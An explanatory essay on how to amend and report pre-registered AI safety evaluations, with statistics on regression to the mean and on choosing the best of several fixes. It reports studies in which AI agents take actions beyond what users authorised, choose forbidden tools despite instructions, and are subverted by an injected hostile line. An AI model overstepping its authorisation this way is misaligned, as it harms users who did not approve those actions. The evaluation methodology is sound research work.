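# Amending a Pre-registered AI Safety Evaluation: How to Report a Fix Tested on the Data That Motivated It

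## What is a frozen evaluation protocol, and why do pilots force changes to it?

An AI safety evaluation tests how often an AI system does something that its developers or users do not want. The evaluators write a set of scenarios, run the system on each one, and have a grader decide whether the unwanted behaviour occurred. The result is usually the share of scenarios in which it did. A frozen evaluation protocol is the written plan for such a test, which the team may no longer change without recording the change. People who can adjust a test after seeing its results tend to adjust it, often without noticing, towards the result they hoped for. Evaluators freeze protocols to guard against this, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. But first runs frequently go wrong, and then the team has to change the protocol.

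### What a safety evaluation measures

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can operate software such as email or a file system, stay within what a user has authorised. Each of their 286 tasks consists of an instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would go beyond the instruction. If a user asks which emails to delete, an agent that deletes a few itself has overstepped, even if the emails were junk. The researchers ran each task once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the record of each run and judged whether any of the listed actions had occurred. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, and in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs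 across the 24 configurations.

Evaluators call this a propensity evaluation because it measures how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, whereas a capability evaluation measures what a system is able to do. Using a language model as the grader is called LLM-as-a-judge. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to check such judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues did this by having one person label 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and that person agreed with 97% of the judge's authorisation labels. The 3% disagreement matters little when the failure rate is near 19%, but it would matter a great deal if the rate were near 1%.

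### What a team freezes

Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reproduces the form that the registration site AsPredicted uses. On the form, researchers state whether any data already exist, what their hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, which conditions they will compare, which analyses they will run, how many observations they will collect and which they will exclude.

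An AI evaluation has more details to fix in advance. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template that asks for the exact model version (a family name is too vague), the generation settings, and the full text of every prompt, since small changes of wording can shift behaviour. If a language model does the grading, its version and instructions go in as well. The template also covers the rules for excluding malformed or refused answers, the main outcome, the statistical test, and the decision rule, which states what result will count as support for the hypothesis. The scenarios belong on the list too. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers went further. On 25 March 2026, they committed to their datasets, 11 configurations, parsing and exclusion rules, and thresholds, as well as a rule for which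 future models they would test. Those models did not exist yet, so nobody could have seen their results.

Researchers can freeze a protocol in a way that makes later edits detectable. For *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of training methods for agents, the researchers computed a hash of the registration file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file, and got time stamps for it from two outside authorities. Practice elsewhere is looser. NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, while *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

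Freezing the protocol clearly separates confirmatory from exploratory work. A test is confirmatory if the team fixed its hypothesis, data and decision rule before seeing the relevant outcomes. An analysis is exploratory if the outcomes it reports helped to shape it; it can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm one. The label depends on what the team actually did. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) registered its hypotheses and thresholds before any measurement, but it called its results exploratory because the freeze prescribed in its registration was never completed.

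An amendment is a dated, recorded change to a frozen protocol, made before the work it governs. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, the frozen protocol required measurements at five points of a training run, but only two of that run's checkpoints remained. The researchers noticed this and amended the plan before the remaining runs. A deviation is any difference between what a team registered and what it did, recorded or not. The team in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had registered five counted runs of an automated research system, excluding its pilot. After seeing the results of three, it rewrote the plan to count the pilot and drop the last run. It had sound reasons, since the pilot's settings matched those of the later runs, and it recorded the change. But it had already seen the pilot's result when it decided to count it, so it reported the change as a deviation. Every amendment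 is also a deviation from the original text, but calling it an amendment adds the claim that the change was made before the work it governs.

A pilot is a small first run to check that the evaluation works. NAAIMES advises evaluators to start with small runs on subsets of the data before the full run. In Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, evaluators run the pilot after registration, then adjust the protocol as needed and document every change. Other teams pilot first and register afterwards, which is why Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompt versions and models they tried along the way. In either order, a team that finds a problem in its pilot will want to act on it.

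### Why there is so much to adjust

Vaccaro lists 31 choices in an experiment with AI agents that researchers can use, knowingly or not, to skew the results. Some concern the model, such as its family, version, temperature (which controls how random the output is), and limits on tokens or turns. Others concern the tools it can use, the order of its instructions, the examples in its prompt, and which scenarios to keep. After collecting the answers, researchers also choose whether to retry or exclude refusals, how to parse odd replies, how to combine repeated runs, and which test to report. Many of these choices have no obviously correct setting, and a dozen wordings, three models and four temperatures are enough to give 144 versions of one experiment.

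Psychologists have long had similar freedom, but recruiting and paying people slows them down. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but they come with fixed test sets and standard metrics. Experiments with AI agents allow the freedom of psychology experiments and are also cheap to rerun. The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, concluded that preregistration offers little when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that researchers need a commitment because cost no longer restrains them. This seems the better argument, because a rerun lets others check the published version of an experiment but not the versions that the researchers tried and dropped. Tests of agents that use software take longer than 30 seconds, but not by enough to change the point. Zhang and colleagues capped each run at five minutes, so 200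 runs would take at most 17 hours one after another, and far less in parallel.

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much the choices can matter, using anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their estimate of something else towards it. The design crossed nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications that a researcher could each defend. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimate moves towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from clearly negative, with estimates moving away from the anchor, to above 1.0. By choosing which specifications to report, a researcher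 could claim that models from three families all show human-like anchoring, or that models do not anchor at all.

Part of that spread is real. Nine models and five questions may well differ in how much anchoring they produce, and a researcher who reported all of them would be honestly describing that variation. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models anchor, but it does establish that defensible designs can lead to opposite conclusions. A team that changes its protocol after a pilot is switching from one such design to another after seeing some results.

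### What pilots turn up

A pilot often reveals that the instrument is broken. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of passing a user's requirements from one AI agent to another. In the first pilot, the software could not read any verdicts from Qwen3-8B, the model meant to check decisions. The model had wrapped each valid answer in an extra layer of formatting, apparently copying an example in its prompt. The researchers added a parsing rule to remove the layer and one sentence about format to the prompts of every condition. They did not change the hypotheses or scoring, and they froze the amended version before running the pilot again. The failure rate on their instrument checks fell to zero. The new rule also recovered all 58 lost verdicts from the old outputs, which is good evidence that the fault was in how the software read the answers.

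Other instruments fail less visibly. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited a test setup built on a widely used agent benchmark. The benchmark's scoring function reset a database to the correct solution and never restored it. Because the setup scored each episode after that reset, it was often grading the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this lowered the agents' success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent scored highest. A pilot that checked only whether the numbers seemed reasonable could easily have missed the error.

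A pilot may also hit a floor or a ceiling, where the unwanted behaviour almost never or almost always occurs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants and found no confirmed instance. When the rate is zero, no safeguard can show an improvement, and the count alone is not enough to tell whether the models are trustworthy or the scenarios too tame. Teams respond by changing the scenarios, and some write the rule for doing so into the plan beforehand, a practice called staged preregistration.

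A pilot can also show that the planned sample is too small. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Chen measured a gap of 1.11 percentage points between two conditions, calculated that the design had only 17% power to detect a gap of that size, and so reported it only as an observation. A drop in a safety failure rate is easier to detect, but it still takes a larger sample than one might expect. To detect a true fall from 20% to 12% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, a team needs roughly 330 separate scenarios in each of the two groups.

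Finally, the instrument may work and the rate may be measurable, but the agent may do what it should not. The team then wants a fix, which could be a training run, a filter or a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any user's request. Some fixes hardly need a statistical test. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), the researchers hid unauthorised tools from the models, so the rate of unauthorised tool choices over 200 tasks was 0% by construction. Instructions are less certain to work. When the researchers instead listed the permitted tools in the system prompt and forbade the rest, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, still chose a forbidden tool in 37.0% of tasks.

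A repaired parser, a harder set of scenarios or a larger sample changes how the team measures but leaves the registered hypothesis unchanged. A fix causes trouble because it adds a new hypothesis, that the fix works. The team formed that hypothesis by studying particular failures, and the scenarios and outputs that contained them are the fix's motivating cases. If the team then runs the same scenarios again, called a second round, it is testing the fix on the cases that suggested it.

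### An invented example

Suppose a team is evaluating an agent that handles office email, files and calendars. The team freezes its protocol and tests the agent once on each of 200 scenarios. The agent takes an unauthorised action in 40 of them, or 20%. The team reads the records and finds that the agent tends to act when a sensible assistant would have checked first, so it adds an "ask before acting" paragraph to the system prompt. Real evaluations have used similar wording. For example, a paragraph in *Mind the GAP* (2026) begins "Before calling any tool, verify that the requested action is authorized".

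The idea is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of those in which they did not. But the agents chose when to ask, so this is only an association, and the team cannot infer from it what effect an instruction to ask would have.

The team records the new paragraph as a dated amendment and reruns the same 200 scenarios. This time the agent takes an unauthorised action in 24 of them, or 12%, a drop of 8 percentage points. A standard two-proportion test pools the two rounds, with 64 failures in 400 runs, and gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for the difference. The drop is about 2.2 standard errors, so p is about 0.03, meaning that if the paragraph had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a hundred.

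The team would like to cite p = 0.03 as evidence that the paragraph makes the agent safer. That calculation assumes that the team chose the comparison before it saw either count, and that the counts come from two separate random samples of scenarios. Neither is true here. The team can still report that the agent overstepped in 40 of 200 runs before the change and in 24 of 200 after it.

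## When does an amendment leave the test intact?

Whether a change spoils a test depends on which part of the test it alters and whether the team had already seen outcomes the change could affect. A change is outcome-blind if the team made it before any member saw those outcomes. A team that has read its pilot results can still amend the plan safely if the main test will use other scenarios, because the pilot does not reveal how those will turn out.

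| What the team changed | Nobody had seen the outcomes it could affect | Somebody had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Intact. The team repairs a fault without knowing which side the repair will help. | Weakened. The repair may be right, but the team may have looked for faults only because it disliked the result. |
| Sample size | Intact. The new number cannot depend on which way the result leans. | Broken, unless the plan already had a rule for it and a stricter threshold. Otherwise the team can stop when it is ahead. |
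| Hypothesis | Intact. It is a new prediction, and the data can still refute it. | Broken for these data. They suggested the hypothesis, so they cannot also test it. |
| Endpoint | Intact. The team cannot pick the measure that happened to move. | Broken for these data. With enough measures to choose from, one will move by chance. |
| Fix | Intact. The fix meets cases that played no part in its design. | Broken on the motivating cases. The team built the fix to suit them. |

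An outcome-blind change can still make a test worse, for example by replacing a good measure with a poor one. The left-hand verdicts mean only that the team cannot have used the change to steer the result. A time stamp alone does not establish which column a change belongs in, because it shows when the team filed the amendment but not what the team had seen by then.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

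The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) contains changes of both kinds and gives the results at every stage. Its aim was to forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave in public use. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a third model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts. The rate of each kind in these simulated replies was the forecast. After release, they measured the actual rates in a sample of about 700,000 conversations.

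Two of their registered hypotheses concerned the accuracy of the forecasts. H1 was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. H2 was that it would be more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. H2 covered only nine of the 20 categories because OpenAI had no such prompts for the rest.

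The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p, and K bad replies out of N, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N, and lower is better. In each category they subtracted the rival's score from the simulation's, then averaged the differences, so a negative average favours the simulation. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible combinations of signs that give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

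The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, filed an amendment with new forecasts. The model was public by then, but the researchers report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The amendment did not change the categories, the measurement period, the hypotheses, the scoring rule or the statistical tests.

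After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures they had registered for the rival methods. A programming error had worsened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They had also miscopied one of the previous model's rates, entering 74 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the simulation's forecast of 127.2 was clearly closer than the wrong figure but much further off than the correct one.

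| Forecasts and data | Had the team seen the outcomes? | H1 (against previous rates) | H2 (against Challenging Prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | No, the model was not yet public | p = 0.642 | p = 0.135 |
| Amended on 20 April | No | p = 0.199 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting both errors | Yes | p = 0.657 | p = 0.047 |

H1 failed at every stage. H2 passed the usual 5% threshold on the amended forecasts, where only 3 of the 512 combinations were as favourable as the real one. After the corrections that number rose to 24, and H2 still passed. Williams and colleagues nevertheless call the final H2 result "post-registration rather than confirmatory", because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

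This strictness is warranted even though both corrections went against the method the team hoped to vindicate, because a team that looks for errors after seeing its results also chooses where to look and when to stop, and it may stop once it finds the result acceptable. The margin was also thin, since two more combinations would have put p above 0.05. No version of H2 is both outcome-blind and based on a sound rival, because the 20 April result used a faulty rival and the correction was made after the team had seen the results. The corrected figure is still fair evidence that the simulation does better than Challenging Prompts, since a copying error has only one right correction and so leaves little room for steering, but the finding needs to be confirmed on a new model release.

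The amendment of 20 April also requires outsiders to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the outcomes, which by then existed inside the company. The original registration in early March did not require this trust, because the outcomes did not exist yet.

### Repairing an instrument without helping yourself

When Chen and colleagues repaired the parser that had lost all 58 verdicts in their first pilot, several features of the design kept the main test intact. The pilot used six tasks about facilities management, while the main study used 48 others about IT access, finance and vendor contracts. The pilot measured only whether the apparatus worked and compared no decision with the correct answer, so the team could not see which method was ahead. The plan had already set pass marks, such as at most 10% unreadable verdicts, and a failed pilot stopped the study until the team froze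 a new version, which it did on 21 October 2026, four days after the original freeze.

Even a fair repair can push a result the way the team hopes. Chen and colleagues wanted to show that a signed list of requirements, which nobody can alter unnoticed as it passes between agents, leads to fewer unsafe decisions than an ordinary structured message. In the failed pilot, the software could not read 67% of the structured messages. A run with an unreadable message ends without a decision, so it cannot end in an unsafe one. Leaving the fault alone would have hidden many of the unsafe decisions made with structured messages, so repairing it favoured the team's hypothesis. The repair was still right, and the team made it before it had any results to favour, but a team that already knew its results would also have had a self-interested motive for making it.

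The same study also shows the opposite temptation, which is to leave a fault unrepaired. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, the parser failed on 3 of 36 tasks because the model wrote a slightly different header before its final answer. This time the fault hurt the signed lists. Having seen results, the researchers left the parser alone. They reported that signed lists completed 28.7 percentage points fewer tasks correctly than structured messages, partly because of failures like these. This was disciplined, but the reported figure still reflected a known fault. Reporting results under both the old parser and a repaired one would have told readers more.

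A repair can also lower some systems' scores more than others. When Chen corrected the scoring fault in the agent benchmark, one agent's score fell by 24.0 points and another's by 33.6. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third.

A team can check for this by rescoring all the stored outputs, from every condition, with the repaired instrument. Suppose the email team finds after its second round that the grader has been counting unsent drafts as sent emails. It fixes the grader and rescores the second round, where the count falls from 24 failures to 18. If it leaves the first round at 40, the drop in the failure rate grows from 8 points to 11. But the fault affected the first round too, and rescoring it might reduce the 40 failures to 31. The drop would then be 6.5 points, less than the original 8.

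Chen's audit suggests two further checks. The first is to see whether labels change only in the direction the fault predicts. If the old scorer had been reading the correct solution instead of the agent's work, the fix should turn passes into fails but never fails into passes. Of 4,320 episodes, 1,244 went from pass to fail and none went the other way. The second check is to rescore episodes that the fault could not have affected. All 137 of these episodes in Chen's audit kept their original labels.

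The repaired grader should also give the right verdict on cases where the answer is known, such as failing an episode in which the agent does nothing and passing the reference solution. Chen planted faults in the scorer to test the checks, which caught 54 of the 57 that clearly changed the scorer's behaviour. The three misses were the same fault in three test settings. It suppressed an error, which disabled the check meant to detect it. Researchers who can should also remove the condition labels from the outputs before writing the repair, because it is hard to favour a condition without knowing which outputs came from it.

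### Changing the endpoint or adding a fix

Repairing a parser lets the team correctly measure the outcome it registered, while adopting a new endpoint changes which outcome is measured. Suppose the email team's second round had again produced 40 failures in 200 runs, so the new paragraph seemed to have had no effect. Somebody reading the records notices that the agent now asks the user a question more often, and proposes making that the main measure.

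The agent may really be asking more often, but the team noticed this measure because it had moved, and it could have counted many others, such as files opened or reply length. If a team tests five unrelated measures at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The team should still report that unauthorised actions did not fall, and describe the rise in questions as an observation. To test that rise properly, it can register the number of questions as an endpoint for future runs.

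A fix designed after the results raises the same difficulty, even if it is frozen before being applied. Chen and colleagues found that inserting one hostile line into the request before the agent listed its requirements often defeated the signed lists. They then designed a filter to check each list before signing. On 12 November 2026 they froze the filter, the analysis and their predictions, then applied the filter to runs they had already recorded. In the three main models, unsafe decisions under the attack fell from 37.5%, 63.9% and 97.2% to zero, but the filter also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests.

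The researchers call this a best case because they took some of the filter's word lists from the wording of the attacks, so it was bound to do well against them. They did not test it against an attacker who used other words. Freezing the filter rules out the possibility that the team adjusted it after seeing its score, but the team had still used the recorded attacks to build it. The email team is in the same position with its "ask before acting" paragraph.

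### Rules written in advance

Staged preregistration leaves a team some freedom to adapt. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and use harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The pilot results determine which branch of the plan the team follows, but the team wrote every branch before seeing them. The idea comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before there are any results.

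Chen and colleagues used such a rule when they predicted that, given the same bad decisions, a simple program would catch more than a language model. The comparison would count as a formal test only if there were at least 60 bad decisions. They expected to fall short with Qwen3-8B but got 61, so the test counted. The program caught 78.7% of them and the language model caught 59.0%. With the other two main models they found only 4 and 11, and reported those comparisons as descriptive. The rule is well made because it depends on the number of bad decisions, which does not show which checker caught more of them.

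Sometimes following a rule like this means giving up part of a planned experiment. Chen had planned to include an agent from a different company in one experiment, but it showed none of the breakdowns under study in 120 pilot episodes, and a rule written before the pilot required dropping it. This halved the experiment and left open whether the findings hold for models from other companies.

A rule can weaken the test even if it is written down in advance. Suppose a plan tells the team to test 100 scenarios per group and, if the result is not significant, to add another 100 and test again. With a 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%, even if the team follows the plan exactly. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team would need a threshold of about 2.9% for each test. A rule can also fail because it is vague. For example, "if the rate is too low, we will adjust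 the scenarios" leaves open both when to act and what to do.

The email team could have registered at the start how it would test a new paragraph, even though it could not write the paragraph until it had seen the failures. For example, the plan might have said that if the agent overstepped in more than 15% of scenarios, the team would write a new instruction and test it on 200 scenarios it had set aside unread.

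### What clinical trials allow

Medical researchers faced these problems long before AI evaluators did. A trial can last for years, and restarting it is expensive and may be unethical, so researchers need ways to change the plan without invalidating the test. Most of their methods depend on blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment.

One method is blind review. ICH E9, the statistical guideline that drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted in the late 1990s, uses the term for the checks statisticians make after the last patient's last measurement and before they learn which patients received which treatment. During this time they can settle the details of the planned analysis, such as how to handle missing values, outliers or patients who broke the trial's rules. They can see the data, but they cannot tell which choice would favour the treatment.

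Another method is the internal pilot, which uses the first part of the trial to check the assumptions behind the sample size. Unlike data from an ordinary pilot, these data stay in the final analysis. The researchers look only at the overall rate for the two groups combined, so that they don't learn the result.

Suppose an evaluation team expects its fix to reduce failures from 20% to 12%, which averages 16% across the two groups, and so plans about 330 scenarios per group. Partway through, a colleague who can see both groups tells the team only that the combined rate is 10%. If the fix removes two-fifths of failures, as the team assumed, the rates in the two groups would be 12.5% and 7.5%, and the team would need about 560 scenarios per group. The team can increase the sample without knowing whether the fix is working. The email team could not have done this, because it ran the old and new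 prompts in separate rounds and saw each total as it came in.

Medicine also has standard rules for disclosing changes. Under CONSORT 2025, the checklist for reports of finished trials, authors report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not specified beforehand, and give the reason. Under SPIRIT 2025, the checklist for trial protocols, investigators state how they will tell the relevant parties about important modifications. Neither checklist forbids changes. Disclosure lets readers judge a change, but it does not make an analysis chosen after the results confirmatory.

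### Five reasons to depart from a plan

In psychology, Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that researchers should not treat every deviation from the plan as a problem. A deviation can lower or raise a test's severity, meaning how likely the test is to show that a claim is false if it is false. Philosophers disagree about how much severity depends on when someone thought of the claim. Lakens lists five situations in which researchers may need to deviate, each of which affects an AI evaluation differently: unforeseen events, errors in the preregistration, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the falsification of auxiliary hypotheses.

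An unforeseen event that has nothing to do with the outcomes usually reduces the information a study collects without biasing its result. When a software fault stopped the launch of their second model's runs, Chen and colleagues lost time and ran a smaller version of the study that was already in their plan. The smaller study made real effects harder to detect, but they had no results from that model yet, so the change did not favour either side.

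Errors in the preregistration are different, because following the plan would make the test worse. If OpenAI's researchers had kept the miscopied rate of 74, they would have tested H1 against a rival that was too easy to beat, and a false claim could have passed more easily. Correcting the rate made the test of H1 more severe, but because they found the error only after seeing the outcomes, the test lost its confirmatory label.

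When a plan leaves out a detail, the team can fill the gap in its own favour. The plan for *Luck Is Not Skill* could be read in two ways about which final test should settle one of its learning claims. The paper reported both. The method under study was ahead by 1.4 points on one reading and 1.5 on the other, and the hypothesis failed either way because it had missed its other criteria. If the two readings had led to different verdicts, the honest conclusion would have been that the plan did not settle the claim.

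An untested assumption can be wrong without anybody noticing. For example, a team might plan to treat its 200 scenarios as independent, then realise that they came from 20 templates with ten variants each. If the correlation between results from the same template is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for independent scenarios, so the 200 scenarios hold only as much information as about 54 independent ones. Switching to an analysis that accounts for the templates makes it harder for a false claim to pass, so the deviation raises severity even if the team makes it late.

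An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that the test relies on but does not examine, such as that the grader can tell a sent email from a draft. If the assumption is false, the registered analysis measures the wrong thing, and the team has to repair or abandon it. A false auxiliary hypothesis is also the easiest of the five reasons to misuse, because after a disappointing result a team can always suggest that the scenarios were too mild or the grader too strict. The team needs evidence for this that does not come from the disappointing result, such as the grader giving the wrong verdict on an episode whose correct verdict is already known.

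## Why does a fix look better on the cases that motivated it?

When the email team reran its 200 scenarios with the "ask before acting" paragraph, unauthorised actions fell from 40 to 24. The paragraph may have caused the whole drop. But part of the drop could have happened even if the paragraph had no effect, and a paragraph that works on these scenarios might do much less on others. Cases that failed once tend to fail less often on a rerun, even if nobody changes the system. If the team tries several fixes and keeps the best, it tends to keep one whose result was partly luck. A fix the team wrote after reading particular failures may also suit those failures better than others.

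### Regression to the mean

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can overstep in a scenario on one run and behave well on the next. One run therefore gives only a rough idea of each scenario's failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once with randomness switched off. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Most of the requests it had seemed to handle safely had a low but nonzero failure rate.

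To work out what this means for a rerun, the email team has to assume how failure rates vary between scenarios. The beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is a convenient choice. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it for the chance that an attack on a model succeeds. Beta(1,4), the version with parameters 1 and 4, has a mean of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which matches the team's 20%. Under this assumption, about 19% of scenarios fail less than 5% of the time, and about 6% fail more than half the time.

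A scenario that has just failed is more likely to have a high failure rate. When we update a beta distribution for a scenario's failure rate, a failure adds 1 to the first parameter and a pass adds 1 to the second. The failure rates of the 40 scenarios that failed then follow Beta(2,4), with a mean of 2/6, or about 33%. Those of the 160 that passed follow Beta(1,5), with a mean of 1/6, or about 17%.

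If the team reruns only the 40 failures without changing anything, about 40 × 2/6 ≈ 13 will fail again, and the other 27 will look repaired. If the team gives each failure up to three more tries and counts any success as a repair, about 37 of the 40 will look repaired. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. The team also misses new failures because it did not rerun the 160 scenarios that had passed. About 160 × 1/6 ≈ 27 of those would have failed this time.

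The size of the effect depends on the assumed distribution. Of the 40 scenarios, 8 would fail again if every scenario had the same 20% failure rate, and all 40 would if each scenario either always failed or never did. Beta(1,4) lies between these extremes. A team that has run each scenario only once cannot tell from its results where its own scenarios fall between them.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured this effect in systems where several AI agents work together on web tasks. They collected 536 failed runs and reran each task up to three times with no change and no guidance, which "repaired" 6.9% of the failures. In one of these repairs, the system was asked how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It had no data, said it was relying on general patterns, and gave an answer that the grader accepted. The researchers also tried two common repair methods.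 Showing the system its failed answer and asking it to reflect repaired 4.3% of the failures, and adding a critic agent repaired 3.7%. A team that tried either method on the failures alone might have thought it worked, even though simply rerunning the tasks repaired more.

Far fewer failures went away here than in the email example because failure was the normal result, occurring in 536 of the 600 original runs. The rare successes regressed instead. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of the 54 failed at least once. In most safety evaluations, as in the email team's, failures are rare, so they tend to disappear when the cases are rerun.

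Switching off the model's randomness, as Luan and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) also switched it off and evaluated an unchanged model twice on 200 maths problems. On the second run, the model solved 6 problems it had failed on the first and failed 9 it had solved. Much of this variation came from the server handling many requests at once. In a separate check, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

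Xu and colleagues then gave the same model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, and it never solved 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. If they had trained the model between the rounds, the training would have seemed to teach it to solve seven new problems. The researchers first thought that requiring at least two correct answers would fix this, because it eliminated all seven. But across all 110 comparisons they could make between evaluations of the untrained model, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still met the stricter rule.

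Rerunning all 200 scenarios removes the effect, because the 27 apparent repairs and the 27 new failures cancel out and the expected total is still 40. The email team did rerun all 200, so regression among the failed scenarios cannot explain its drop to 24. Regression could still exaggerate the fix's benefit if the team reported only the scenarios that had originally failed. Suppose the paragraph cuts every scenario's failure rate by two-fifths. Then about 8 of the original 40 failures will fail again, along with 16 of the 160 scenarios that had passed, for a total of 24. The team could truthfully report that it had repaired 32 of 40 failures, or 80%, but 27 of the 40 would have passed on a rerun without the fix, and the fix removes only 40% of failures overall.

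Regression can also affect the whole run's total if the team writes a fix only because the pilot's total was high. Under the previous section's rule, the team writes a new instruction if the agent oversteps in more than 15% of scenarios. Suppose the true rate is exactly 15%, or 30 failures on average. A little under half of all pilots will exceed the limit by chance, and those pilots will average about 34 failures. A rerun will average 30, so the team will tend to see a drop of about 4 even if its new instruction does nothing. If the true rate is 20%, nearly every pilot exceeds the limit, and the expected drop from regression is only about half a failure. The bias matters most when the true rate is close to the 15% limit.

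### Choosing the best of several fixes

Most teams try more than one wording of a fix. Suppose the email team tries ten, runs each on all 200 scenarios, and keeps the one with the fewest failures. If none of the wordings has any effect, each run is equivalent to another run of the unfixed agent.

The counts will still differ. A scenario with failure rate p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the count. Under Beta(1,4) the average of p(1 − p) is 2/15, or about 0.133, so the variance over 200 scenarios is about 26.7 and the standard deviation is about 5.2 failures. The lowest of ten such counts will usually be well below 40. If K is the number of wordings, n the number of scenarios and v the average of p(1 − p), then:

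expected lowest count ≈ 0.2n − κ(K) × √(nv)

Here κ(K) is the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral equivalent to κ(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx, where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For ten draws, κ is about 1.54. The best of the ten useless wordings should show about 40 − 1.54 × 5.2 ≈ 32 failures, which looks like a 4-point improvement.

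Dividing by n gives the bias in the failure rate, κ(K) × √(v/n). The table shows how many percentage points the best of several useless wordings would seem to gain.

| Useless wordings tried | 50 scenarios | 200 scenarios | 800 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The bias grows quickly over the first few tries and slowly after that. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of scenarios, so a team needs four times as many scenarios to halve it.

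The email team's drop of 16 failures is larger than the 8 that luck would give the best of ten useless wordings on average. But the first round's count of 40 was also affected by chance. Allowing for that, the best of ten useless wordings would beat the first round by 16 or more about 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single useless wording. (The earlier p-value of 0.03 is higher because it also counted rises of the same size.) The same result is therefore much weaker evidence if the team tried nine other wordings first, and readers can't know this unless the team reports how many it tried.

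Even one wording produces a bias if the team keeps it only when the failure count falls. The difference between two runs of the unchanged agent has a standard deviation of about 7.3 failures, so a useless wording that passes this filter appears to prevent about 6 failures on average. This bias can add to regression to the mean. If the team tests its ten useless wordings only on the 40 failures, regression to the mean lowers the expected count to 13, and picking the best wording lowers it to about 9. The team would then seem to have fixed about 31 of the 40 failures with a useless wording.

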